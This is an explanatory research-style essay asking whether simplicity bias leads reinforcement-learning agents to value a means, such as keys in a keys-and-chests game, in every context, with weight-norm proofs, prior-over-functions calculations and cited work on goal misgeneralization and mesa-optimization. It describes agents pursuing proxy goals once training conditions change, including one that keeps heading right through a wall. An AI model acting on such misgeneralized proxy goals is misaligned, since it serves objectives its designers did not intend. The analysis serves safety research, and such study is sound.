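# Does simplicity bias make neural networks value a feature in every context, or only where it is useful?

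## What it means for a learned value to depend on context

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and occasionally receives a number that scores what has just happened. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. In most modern systems, the part that changes is a neural network, which consists of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. Training usually uses gradient descent, which changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error.

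An agent trained this way can come to pursue things that were only useful for getting reward. In a game where only locked chests pay reward, the agent has to learn to pick up keys. It could learn this with the condition that makes keys useful (keys are good while a chest is left to open) or without it (keys are good). The agent would play the same way in either case until the chests run out. One argument in AI safety implies that gradient descent will tend to drop the condition, because the shorter lesson is simpler. The opposing view is that a large network needs very little extra capacity to represent the condition, so it will learn the condition wherever it helps.

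### How a means acquires value

Many agents contain a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation, or state. Later reward counts for less: each step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor γ, a number a little below 1. A common way to learn the estimate is temporal-difference learning, which compares neighbouring moments. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the procedure applies the update

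V(s) ← V(s) + α·(r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)),

where α sets the size of the correction. Suppose that opening a chest pays 1 and ends the game, and that γ = 0.9. The value of the state just before the opening drifts towards 1. The value of the state before that drifts towards 0.9, although no reward arrives on leaving it, because it leads to a state worth 1. After enough games, the state in which the agent has just picked up a key, four steps from the reward, is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73.

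The key now has instrumental value, meaning that it is valuable only because it leads to something else of value. But the update stores this value only as a number, without recording that the chest was the reason for it.

People easily drop values that depend on context when the context changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) imagines someone who pockets their car keys to go and buy chocolate, then takes them out again after hearing on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate. For Yudkowsky, instrumental value depends entirely on beliefs about consequences. In his small decision system, only outcomes have utility. Giving penicillin to a sick sister scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3 only because those are her believed chances of living, so the scores would change if those beliefs changed.

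A planner that recomputed everything each time would need no separate rule about when keys matter. But that takes a lot of computation, so practical planners cache instrumental values and reuse them. Yudkowsky calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction" because a planner sometimes has to discard the cached value and recompute it. A learned value function is a large collection of cached values, and nothing revises them once training stops.

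How much harm a stale value does depends on the environment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a bad case with three states. The reward is 0 in an idle state, −1 per step in a halfway state, and a large number M in a goal state. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the idle state and waits there for a long time. Suppose a faulty reward function assigns M/20 to the halfway state instead of −1. With M = 100 and a wait of about 100 steps, the faulty function gives roughly 1 per step for cycling through the states and 5 per step for staying in the halfway state. An agent that maximizes the faulty reward therefore never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

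Their result concerns reward functions that a system infers from human choices, so it applies to a network's own value function only by analogy. It also requires a means that the agent can keep pursuing indefinitely. Where keys are few and soon collected, the same confusion might only waste some steps.

### Why one lesson spreads to many situations

The problem would hardly arise if the agent kept its values in a table with a separate entry for every state. A state with a key and a chest would have a different entry from a state with a key and no chest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, explains that each update to such a table changes a single entry. The agent must therefore visit almost every state it needs to know about, which is impossible in a large game.

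A neural network estimates the values of different states from shared features, which are quantities it computes from its input, such as whether a key is in view. When the agent finds that a state with a key was worth more than expected, the correction raises its estimate for other states with keys, including some it has never seen. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a dilemma, because an update for one state disturbs the estimates for many others, but this speeds up learning when the states are alike.

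Sudden changes in value make the disturbance harder to contain. When the last chest is opened, for example, a leftover key drops from full value to none in one step. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (Penedones, Vincent and colleagues, 2018) shows that a network's errors near such a jump spread outward, because temporal-difference learning uses each estimate as the target for the one before it. The paper proves that, in a simple chain of states, this happens whenever the network's fit is imperfect.

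### The key and the chest

Let f = 1 if a key is present and 0 if not, and let c = 1 if a locked chest remains and 0 if not. Ignoring distance and discounting, the true value of the situation is f·c.

A value feature is a quantity inside the network that raises or lowers its estimate of how good a situation is. The network could use the key as a context-free, or ungated, value feature:

V = w·f,

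where w is a learned weight. The key then adds the same amount everywhere. Or the network could make the contribution depend on the chest:

V = w·g(c)·f.

Here g is the gate, the part of the network that detects the context and switches the key's contribution on or off. A correct gate has g(1) = 1 and g(0) = 0. With w = 1, the two forms compare as follows.

| Key present (f) | Chest remains (c) | True value | Ungated | Gated |
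|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two forms differ only in the row with a key and no chest. If c = 1 throughout training, that row never appears, so both forms have zero error on every example, and more data of the same kind can't separate them. Training also never uses the value of g(0), so even a network that has a gate could leave it open when there is no chest. The choice between the two forms must therefore depend on the network's architecture, its starting weights, or a bias in gradient descent towards some functions over others. The bias at issue here is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions when several fit the data.

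Training is seldom so one-sided. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the true goal of collecting chests with a proxy goal that also rewards collecting keys. On most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to similar behaviour, though the proxy favours picking up keys a little too early. On most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the proxy leads the agent to take long detours. Training only on the first kind of level gives a weak signal in favour of the gate, and much of the disagreement is about whether that is enough.

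### The argument for the ungated form

The case for expecting V = w·f joins several claims that authors have made separately, mostly about whole goals rather than single value features. Put together, and put as strongly as possible, it runs:

1. In training, keys nearly always appear while chests remain, so the ungated and gated forms fit the data almost equally well.
2. Among functions that fit almost equally well, gradient descent tends to settle on a simple one.
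3. The ungated form is simpler. The gated form needs everything the ungated form needs, plus a detector for c and some way of making one signal control another.
4. The ungated form also pays off sooner. A path from keys to value reduces error at once. A gate on that path reduces error only after the path exists, and then only in the rare states where c = 0.
5. So training arrives at w·f and stays there, and the agent goes on valuing keys when no chest is left.

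In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) state the general version of premise 1. They discuss mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves search for good plans according to some internal objective, and point out that training data often cannot distinguish the intended objective from many others that would have scored as well. They also assert premise 2 for almost all training procedures. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on several games, including a keys-and-chests maze. They too expect agents to pick up proxies that rest on simpler features, but they offer an alternative explanation as well. A proxy can be denser than the real goal, meaning that the agent encounters it more often.

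Premise 3 has weaker support. Hubinger and colleagues argue that far more wrong objectives than right ones fit the training data, so some wrong one is probably simpler than any right one. That does not show that a particular wrong objective is simple. The comparison is more direct for the key, because the gated function contains the ungated one as a part. A network cannot replace the gate with a separate term for the chest, because the sum a·f + b·c + d needs a = 1 to be right while a chest remains and a = 0 to be right afterwards. The gate therefore makes the function more complex by most measures, whether one counts weights, bits or the chance that a random network computes the function, but this argument does not show how much more complex.

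Premise 4 adapts what Hubinger and colleagues call subprocess interdependence. Gradient descent improves each part of a network given the other parts as they currently are, so parts with few dependencies tend to develop first. Their conclusion is weaker than premise 5 because they expect networks to start with proxies and then possibly improve, so a gate could still develop later.

They also argue that built-in proxies save computation. A child that avoided stubbing its toe only after working out the effect on its chances of reproducing twenty years later would be at a disadvantage. This is a good reason to cache the value of a key, but a much weaker reason to cache it without its condition, because a value that depends on a chest being present can also be cached, and checking for a chest takes very little time.

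### The capacity reply

A defender of the gated form can accept that a gate costs something and deny that the cost decides anything:

1. What matters is the cost of the gate compared with the error it removes.
2. Most of the cost is already paid. An agent that opens chests has to detect chests, so the network computes c anyway, and the gate needs only a connection from c to the path that carries the key's value.
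3. A larger network has more units to spare, so a gate takes up a smaller share of them and displaces nothing useful.
4. Varied training does include states with a key and no chest, and in every one of them the ungated form makes an error.
5. So large networks with varied training should learn the gate, and ungated values should mostly turn up in small networks or after narrow training.

Hubinger and colleagues come closest to the third step. They trace part of simplicity bias to limited capacity, because a small network has to compress to perform well at all. They add that a network with large capacity is less likely to represent its objective only approximately. But they also list other sources of simplicity bias, including the architecture itself and explicit penalties on the weights, and adding units does not obviously remove those.

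The reply is weakest when c = 1 throughout the training data. Its fourth step is then false, and even a simple gate adds complexity without reducing error. When some examples have c = 0, the two sides disagree about what a larger network changes. Adding units makes the gate a smaller fraction of the network, but it may not change the difference in complexity between w·f and w·g(c)·f. The reply succeeds if training responds to the fraction. If training responds to the difference instead, size alone does little, and whether the network learns the gate depends on how much of the data has c = 0.

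### Shard theory's contextual values

Shard theory seems at first to support the reply. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it as an account of human values in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). A notice of the essay from the Center for Human-Compatible AI describes values as "shards", influences on decisions that reinforcement has built up and that particular contexts activate. For example, seeing a friend smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) applies the same idea to artificial agents. Rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens the computations that recognize and seek trash, but does not by itself make reward the agent's goal.

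However, "contextual" is a weaker term than "gated". In David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022), a baby that has enjoyed a lollipop acquires a computation that makes it reach for bright red disks whenever one is in view. The equivalent computation for keys would be activated by f. It would be contextual in the shard theorists' sense because it is inactive when there is no key, but it doesn't check c, so it is still w·f.

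Udell's account gives reasons both for and against expecting a learned value to include a check for context. He allows that shards can share feature detectors, as the second step of the capacity reply requires. But he also supposes that the brain assigns credit imprecisely, perhaps to everything that became active in the last 30 seconds. He thinks simple learners pick up many proxies that happened to work, and that more kinds of input activate a shard with experience. Shard theory therefore predicts that values have triggers, but does not predict whether a trigger will match the condition that made the valued thing useful.

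*Shard theory is it true for humans*, a critique from psychology and neuroscience, agrees that conditioning depends on context but argues that conscious planning can override it. For example, a dieter might reach for juice and then take water instead. If something similar holds for artificial agents, a planner could suppress the appeal of a useless key even though the value feature still responded to keys in every context.

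### Faults that look alike from outside

An agent that collects keys after the last chest is open may have no gate, as we would expect from the simplicity argument, or it may have a gate that depends on the wrong cue. Suppose that in training a torch burned whenever a locked chest remained. If d = 1 when the torch is lit, the network could learn V = w·g(d)·f, which works perfectly until someone lights a torch in a maze without chests. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar confusion about a whole goal. If every door in training is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to reach red things. Simplicity bias could also cause the network to use the wrong cue if the torch is easier to detect than the chest. But that network would still have learned a gate, which is evidence against the claim that gates are too complex to learn.

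The gate may instead work correctly throughout training but fail in a new situation. For example, it may respond only to locked chests in training, then respond to an open chest of an unfamiliar design because the agent mistakes it for a locked one. This is a perception error, and better recognition of chests would fix it without changing how the agent values keys.

A wrong cue is not always easy to distinguish from a correct gate that fails, because the real condition is usually more complicated than it looks. A chest behind a solid wall gives a key no value, so strictly c should mean "a locked chest remains and the agent can reach it". Yudkowsky's *Leaky Generalizations* illustrates the general point with a machine that opens a box when someone presses the right sequence of keys. Pressing most keys three times works, but one key burns the money inside, and no rule about the keys alone is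 both simple and right.

We can distinguish these cases by changing one thing at a time, such as removing the chest from a familiar maze while leaving the key. If there is no gate, the value estimate doesn't change. If the gate depends on the torch, the estimate changes only with the presence of the torch. If the gate correctly depends on the chest but fails to detect new chest designs, the estimate falls as it should in familiar mazes and is wrong only with unfamiliar chests.

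It is important to examine an agent's value estimates directly because its behaviour can differ from them. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with two components, a critic that estimates value and an actor that chooses moves. In one of their games, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. The critic learned to give its highest estimates to positions at that wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

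## How much a gate adds to a network's weights

The argument for the ungated form needs its third premise, that a gate makes a function more complex. How much more complex depends on whether we measure the length of the shortest program that computes the function, the number of units it needs, the size of the weights it needs, or how long training takes to find it. A function can be simple by one of these measures and complex by another, even in an example as small as the key and the chest.

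### Several meanings of "simple"

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) separates three meanings of "simplicity" that discussions of AI goals often mix up. "Re-writing simplicity" is how long a network's algorithm would be if rewritten in a language such as Python. "Parameter simplicity" depends on how many parameters (weights and biases) the network uses to encode the algorithm. "Trivial simplicity" means a high prior probability, which makes it true by definition that simple things are likely. Carlsmith does not assume "simplicity realism", his term for the view that the different measures all imperfectly track one objective property.

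He mostly works with parameter simplicity because it is clear why training would favour it: parameters saved on one task can be used for another. But parameter counts can also mislead. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have only one parameter, α, but form a class with infinite capacity by a standard measure. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as an open question whether networks minimize any precise kind of complexity, and if so, which.

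A gate seems to add very few parameters to a network. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, any of which could become its goal. Picking out one of them takes 50 bits, so at one parameter per bit the model needs about 50 parameters to point at a concept it already has. That is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. A gate on the key would need a similar pointer to the chest detector. Carlsmith offers this estimate as an intuition pump and doubts that we should rely on the picture of pointers. The estimate also compares the added parameters with the size of the whole network, and the two sides disagree about whether that comparison matters.

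### A cost that training penalizes

The size of the weights is easier to connect with training. Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and so favours functions that small weights can compute. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out what this favours in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With ReLU(z) = max(0, z), the whole network computes

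V(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) + constant,

where wᵢ holds the input weights of unit i and aᵢ is its output weight. The penalty is half the sum of all the squared weights, ½Σᵢ(aᵢ² + |wᵢ|²). Biases are free.

Doubling a unit's input weights and bias while halving its output weight leaves the function unchanged. The same function therefore has many possible penalties, and the smallest comes from balancing the two sides so that |aᵢ| = |wᵢ|. The unit's penalty is then |aᵢ|·|wᵢ|, its output weight times the length of its input weights. So the cost of a function is the smallest possible value of

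Σᵢ |aᵢ|·|wᵢ|.

Savarese and colleagues solved the problem for functions of one input, and *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) studied functions of several inputs. The calculation below is original and applies their measure of weight size to the key and the chest, with f and c as the inputs.

### The price of one gate

A single unit, ReLU(f), computes the ungated value. Its input weights are (1, 0) and its output weight is 1, so its cost is 1. This is the lowest possible cost, because the value has to rise by 1 when a key appears, and a unit's output can't change by more than its cost when one input goes from 0 to 1.

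The gated value also takes only one unit:

V = √2·ReLU((f + c − 1)/√2).

The sum f + c − 1 is 1 when there is both a key and a chest, and 0 or −1 otherwise, so the unit outputs exactly f·c. The input weights are 1/√2 each, so they form a vector of length 1. The output weight is √2, so the unit adds √2, or about 1.41, to the size of the network's weights.

To see that no network does better, consider the interaction term

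D = V(1,1) − V(1,0) − V(0,1) + V(0,0),

where the first number in each bracket is f and the second is c. D is the amount a key adds when a chest remains, minus the amount it adds when none does. For any sum of separate functions of f and c, D = 0. For the gated value, D = 1. The proof asks how much of D a unit can supply.

1. Rescale every unit so that its input weights (w_f, w_c) have length 1. Its cost is then |a|.
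2. Adding a key changes the unit's weighted sum by w_f. ReLU never moves in the opposite direction to its input, and never by more, so its output changes by something between 0 and w_f. This holds with or without a chest. The unit's contribution to D is a times the difference between the two changes, so it is at most |a|·|w_f|.
3. The same reasoning with the chest in place of the key gives a limit of |a|·|w_c|.
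4. Since w_f² + w_c² = 1, the smaller of |w_f| and |w_c| is at most 1/√2. A unit of cost 1 therefore supplies at most 1/√2 of D.
5. The constant at the end of V cancels out of D, so the units must supply all of it. Their total cost is at least 1 ÷ (1/√2) = √2.

In this small setting, the gate raises the minimum weight penalty by 41%, which is enough for the simplicity argument to hold if c = 1 throughout training. The network then only has to output 1 with a key and 0 without one, and the minimum penalty for doing so is 1. Any input weight on the chest makes w longer without helping to tell the two cases apart, so every network that reaches the minimum ignores the chest and computes the ungated value.

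Further conditions add surprisingly little. Suppose a key is useful only if k conditions hold at once: a chest remains, the agent can reach it, the key fits, and so on. The unit

√(k+1)·ReLU((f + c₁ + … + c_k − k)/√(k+1))

is 1 when everything holds and 0 otherwise, so the gate costs at most √(k+1). That is 2 for three conditions and 3 for eight. It is also the minimum. Switching off any one of the k+1 inputs must lower the value from 1 to 0, which makes k+1 drops of 1 each, and a unit of cost 1 can supply at most √(k+1) of their total.

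The strength of the signals matters more than the number of conditions. If the chest detector outputs 10 instead of 1, the unit needs only a tenth of the weight on it, and the weight penalty for the gated value is √1.01, or about 1.005. If the detector outputs 0.1, the penalty is about 10.05. This supports the capacity reply, which assumes that an agent that opens chests already detects them. But the detector's signal has to be strong in the layer that computes value, because amplifying a faint signal first takes larger weights elsewhere in the network.

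### Other measures, other prices

The figure of 1.41 depends partly on leaving biases out of the penalty. Savarese and colleagues warn that penalizing them would substantially change their results, and *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (2023) shows one such change, which is that the solutions with the smallest penalty use few units. The gate above needs a bias and the ungated unit does not, so penalizing biases widens the gap between their penalties.

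The choice of training algorithm can reduce how much a gate adds. Adam, the usual algorithm for training language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known result about linear classifiers, that plain gradient descent tends towards the solution with the shortest weight vector, while Adam tends towards the one whose largest weight is smallest. If "length" in the formula means the largest input weight, the formula gives 1 for both ReLU(f + c − 1) and ReLU(f), so the gate adds nothing.

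The step from linear classifiers to the key and the chest is only an analogy, but Vasudeva and colleagues found a similar difference in two-layer ReLU networks. They generated one class of points around a single centre and the other around two centres, so that the best boundary between them was bent and used both inputs. Networks trained with gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used only the first input, while those trained with Adam learned a bent one that used both. They proved this for unlimited data and a version of Adam without momentum, and also found that Adam did better than gradient descent on several image and text datasets with misleading cues.

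*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) proposes another measure, the degree of nonlinearity. By this measure, f has degree 1 and f·c has degree 2.

| Measure | Ungated: ReLU(f) | Gated: ReLU(f + c − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 1 | 1 |
| Nonzero weights and biases | 2 | 4 |
| Weight cost, biases free | 1 | 1.41 |
| Weight cost of this unit, biases penalized | 1 | 1.73 |
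| Weight cost by largest input weight | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of the polynomial | 1 | 2 |

The gate has no advantage in any row, which is some support for premise 3. But two rows are ties, and in the rest the ratio ranges from 1.4 to 2.

For large functions, theory partly shows that the measures agree. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) considers transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and store their weights with limited precision. If K is the length of the shortest program for a function, the smallest weights that compute it grow in proportion to K/log K. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) connects a weighted sum of a network's parameters with the size of the smallest logical circuit for the function.

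Neither result is precise enough to show how much a single gate adds to the weights. Musat's holds in the limit of very long programs, where the ratio between the two quantities can approach its limit even while they differ by much more than one gate. Jacot's guarantee holds only to within a square, so if the best circuit has 1,000 parts, the method might settle for one with up to a million, ignoring constants. That margin is far too wide to detect a single AND. Musat also notes that the theorem concerns the best possible weights and doesn't cover how training reaches them. The figure of √2 likewise describes how much a gate adds to the weights, and doesn't predict what gradient descent will learn.

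### When the network can multiply

A ReLU unit imitates multiplication by adding and cutting off. Other architectures multiply directly. Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, study layers that combine an input x with a context z as

zᵀWx + zᵀU + Vx + b,

where W, U, V and b are learned and V is a weight matrix, not a value. With x = f and z = c, setting W to 1 and the rest to 0 gives f·c exactly. They show that many familiar devices are special cases, including gates that scale each feature separately. Attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much each position in a text draws on each other position, also works by multiplying signals.

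They then measured how many parameters a network needs to learn some simple functions of two inputs to a fixed accuracy. For gating, the number seemed to grow exponentially with the size of the inputs in an ordinary network, but only quadratically in a multiplicative one. Adding the inputs together was easier for the ordinary network. The tasks differ, which may explain why the gating result looks much worse for ordinary networks than a 41% increase. Their inputs were vectors of continuous numbers, whereas the chest is a switch with two positions, which a ReLU unit handles exactly.

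Their reinforcement-learning experiment is closer to the key example. They trained one agent on 30 first-person games, using a context signal that acted by multiplication on the layer that produces both actions and value estimates. The agent did better than one with a separate output layer for each game. It did about as well or better when it inferred the context from its own memory instead of receiving the game's label. So an agent can find a useful context and apply it to its values without being given a label. However, all 30 games were in training and the agent lost reward whenever it confused them, whereas an agent trained with a chest that never runs out loses no reward by ignoring the context.

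A hypernetwork goes further by using one network to generate the weights of a second from the context. The second network then processes the input. In *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks*, Galanti and Wolf (2020) compared this with the usual method of adding the context to the input. To approximate a smooth function of m₁ ordinary inputs and m₂ context inputs within error ε, the usual method can need on the order of ε^−(m₁+m₂) parameters. A hypernetwork needs only about ε^−m₁ + ε^−m₂ if the right weights depend on the context in a sufficiently regular way. With three inputs of each kind and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 2,000 parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants.

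The saving is large because the context may change the function in almost any way, but turning one feature on or off requires little of that freedom. Galanti and Wolf add that gradient descent may not find a compact solution even if one exists, although hypernetworks outperformed the usual method in their experiments.

Current language models have multiplication built into attention and often into the layers between attention layers. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes SwiGLU as a standard component of modern transformers. A SwiGLU layer computes two weighted sums of its input for each unit, passes one through a smooth variant of ReLU, and multiplies the results. *CP-MLPs* (2026) explains that the second sum lets a unit detect one thing and pass on another, so a single unit can compute products that would require several units if each used one sum for both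 jobs.

A separate gate is convenient but not essential. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU, which has no separate gate, and found a difference in training loss of about 1% at most. The gate also uses parameters, and *ParGLU* (2026) points out that a squared-ReLU layer with the same number of parameters can be wider. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that gated layers mainly speed up training. At equal training error, networks with and without them had similar gaps between training and test error. Those tests don't show what either kind of network does in a context missing from training, but they give no sign that gated layers make a network much more selective in general.

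Still, gating the key's value adds nothing to the penalty if the unit works by multiplication. Take a simplified gated unit, a·(p·x)·(q·x), with no biases and the same penalty of half the sum of squared weights. It computes f·c with a penalty of 1.5, with all three nonzero weights equal to 1. The ungated value also has a penalty of 1.5, because the unit has to multiply f by something, and f itself gives the lowest penalty. Even if c = 1 throughout training, the single unit with the lowest penalty is partly gated. It computes f·(f + c)/2, which values a key at 1 with a chest and at ½ without one.

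Transformers reduce some of this advantage because their residual connections carry each feature past the layer unchanged. An ungated value can therefore skip the multiplying units and go straight to the output, while a gated value still needs one. Premise 3 still holds in most transformers, but the difference is only one more unit of a kind the network already has in large numbers. That difference could be enough to favor the ungated value if the training data never includes a key without a chest. If the data does include one, the extra unit is too small a difference to keep the gate from forming unless some other bias also works against it.

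## Which functions wide networks favour before training

The starting weights could create such a bias. A network with random weights already computes some function of its inputs, and the probability of each function is called the prior over functions. Some functions are far more probable than others. If far more weight settings make a network value a key everywhere than make it value the key only while a chest remains, gradient descent is more likely to produce a network that values the key everywhere, unless the data rule that out.

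### Counting functions in a random network

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) made an early measurement of this prior in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had 7 inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and a yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ such lists. They drew up to ten billion random sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, although even one repeat would be extremely unlikely if all functions were equally probable. They estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which means that much of each list repeats earlier stretches of it.

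Simple functions fill more of weight space partly because they leave more weights free. A network that always outputs 0 can have almost any weights if its last bias is negative enough, whereas an irregular list of outputs constrains most of them. There is also a more general argument from algorithmic information theory. Anyone who knew the architecture could work out every function's probability and give the probable ones short code words, using about log₂(1/P) bits for a function of probability P. A probable function therefore always has a short description. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a practical version of this bound,

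P(h) ≤ 2^(−a·K(h) + b),

where K(h) is the approximate description length of the function h, and a and b depend on the network but not on h.

This bound is too coarse to settle the question of a single gate. It is only an upper bound, so a simple function can still be improbable, and a difference of a bit or two between the gated and ungated forms could easily be lost in the gap between the bound and the actual probabilities. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, point out that the argument shows which way a bias would run but doesn't prove that a network is biased at all. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that any actual predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, so it has a simplicity bias by that measure. Calling a network "biased towards simplicity" is therefore informative only if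 we chose the measure independently.

### Many complex functions against a few simple ones

To find out whether the prior affects what networks learn, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, changed it. They used ten-layer networks with tanh units, which pass their input through a smooth S-shaped curve. If the starting weights of such a network are large enough, it enters a chaotic regime, where each layer amplifies small differences between inputs. The prior then favours simple functions less strongly. (In ReLU networks, larger starting weights barely changed it.)

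The researchers trained both kinds of tanh network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the chaotic networks did much worse than those with ordinary starting weights. The ordinary networks usually settled on a function simpler than the target, and the chaotic ones on a more complex one. The simplicity argument would predict the same preference for simpler functions when the training data leave a gate undecided.

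The chaotic networks still had a strong simplicity bias by most standards. Their simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. But they produced mostly complex functions, because the number of functions doubles with every extra bit of description length. To offset this growth, a prior has to halve the probability of each function with every extra bit. The ordinary networks came close to this, so each level of complexity had about the same total probability.

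This matters for the key because there are many ways to value it conditionally and only one way to value it unconditionally, so the unconditional function could be the most probable single function and still be less probable than all the conditional ones combined.

### One threshold unit, worked exactly

None of these papers treats the key and the chest, but a network with a single unit is small enough to work out exactly. Suppose the value is just yes or no, and the unit outputs 1 if

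w_f·f + w_c·c + b > 0

and 0 otherwise. Draw w_f, w_c and b independently from the same Gaussian distribution, centred on 0. Multiplying all three by the same positive number changes nothing, so only the direction of the vector (w_f, w_c, b) matters, and every direction is equally likely. The probability of a function is therefore the share of a sphere's surface that its directions cover.

Let −1 stand for "absent" and +1 for "present". The unit then computes "f" exactly when w_f > |w_c| + |b|, because w_f has to outweigh the other weight and the bias combined for every input. The four possible inputs correspond to four planes, which cut the sphere into 14 regions, one for each function the unit can compute. Eight regions are triangles and belong to functions of both inputs, such as "f and c". Each has an area of arccos(23/27) out of a total of 4π, or 4.4%. The other six regions are four-sided,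 cover 10.8% each, and belong to "f", "c", their opposites, "always 0" and "always 1".

The probabilities change if 0 stands for "absent" instead of −1:

| Function | Inputs −1 or +1 | Inputs 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 10.8% | 27.7% |
| f | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| f and c | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| f unless c | 4.4% | 3.5% |

"f unless c" is also a gated value, but here c switches off the key's value. A network would use this form if, for example, it detected that every chest was open instead of detecting that one remained locked. With 0/1 inputs, this kind of gate is more than twice as probable as "f and c". A large negative weight on c is enough to cancel the key's value, but "f and c" needs two weights that overcome b together but not separately.

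The ungated form wins every comparison in the table, by a factor of 2.5 with −1/+1 inputs and by 3.3 or 1.4 with 0/1 inputs. Its advantage is 0.4 to 1.7 bits. This somewhat supports premise 3 of the simplicity argument, but the advantage is small and depends on how the network represents a missing chest.

Suppose next that c = 1 throughout training, and we draw random weights until the unit fits the training data. With −1/+1 inputs, the unit computes "f" 55% of the time, "f and c" 22% of the time, and "f or not c" 22% of the time. The last of these gives a high value to everything once the chests are gone.

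With a second context signal that also never changes during training, the weights fit the data when w_f > |b + w₁ + w₂|, which has probability 1/6. They ignore both context signals when w_f > |b| + |w₁| + |w₂|, which has probability 1/24. So a quarter of the units that fit are ungated, although "f" is still more than twice as probable as any other single function that fits. Most of the alternatives make the value of a key depend on context without being correct gates.

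### Why a gate that is mostly closed can win

With 0/1 inputs, the most probable function in the table is "always 0". Mingard and colleagues (2019) studied this preference using a function's entropy, which measures how evenly its outputs divide between 0 and 1. Constant functions have the lowest entropy. For a threshold unit with n inputs of 0 or 1 and no b, they proved that the number of inputs mapped to 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Far fewer functions output 1 on only one or two inputs than on half of them, so each nearly constant function is more probable. Including b strengthened the preference for low entropy in their experiments. They also proved that, in the limit of infinite width, each added ReLU layer strengthens this preference.

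A gate makes a value more nearly constant, because the value is 0 whenever the gate is closed. This can be enough to reverse the comparison and make the gated form more likely than the ungated one. For example, a unit might have no b and 0/1 inputs, with a key that is useful only when none of several other signals is present. The gated form is then 1 for only one input, the one with the key and no other signal, so the theorem gives its probability directly. The ungated form requires the key's weight to exceed the combined size of all the other weights, which becomes less likely as signals are added.

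| Signals that switch the key off | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1.6% |

The two forms are equally probable with one signal, but with three signals the gated form is three times as probable. A function in which a key is rarely useful is closer to one in which the key is never useful than to one in which it is always useful.

Average sensitivity, another common measure of simplicity, gives a similar result. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of single changes to that input that would flip the output. For "f" it is 1 everywhere. For "f and c" it is 2 when both are present, 1 when only one is, and 0 when neither is, so the average is also 1. Adding another condition lowers the average to 0.75.

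Transformers seem to prefer functions with low sensitivity. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings of bits after flipping some of the bits at random. The transformers often learned a simpler function than the one that produced the labels, although their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible. LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, have a weaker bias towards low sensitivity, but they also failed to learn from noisy inputs.

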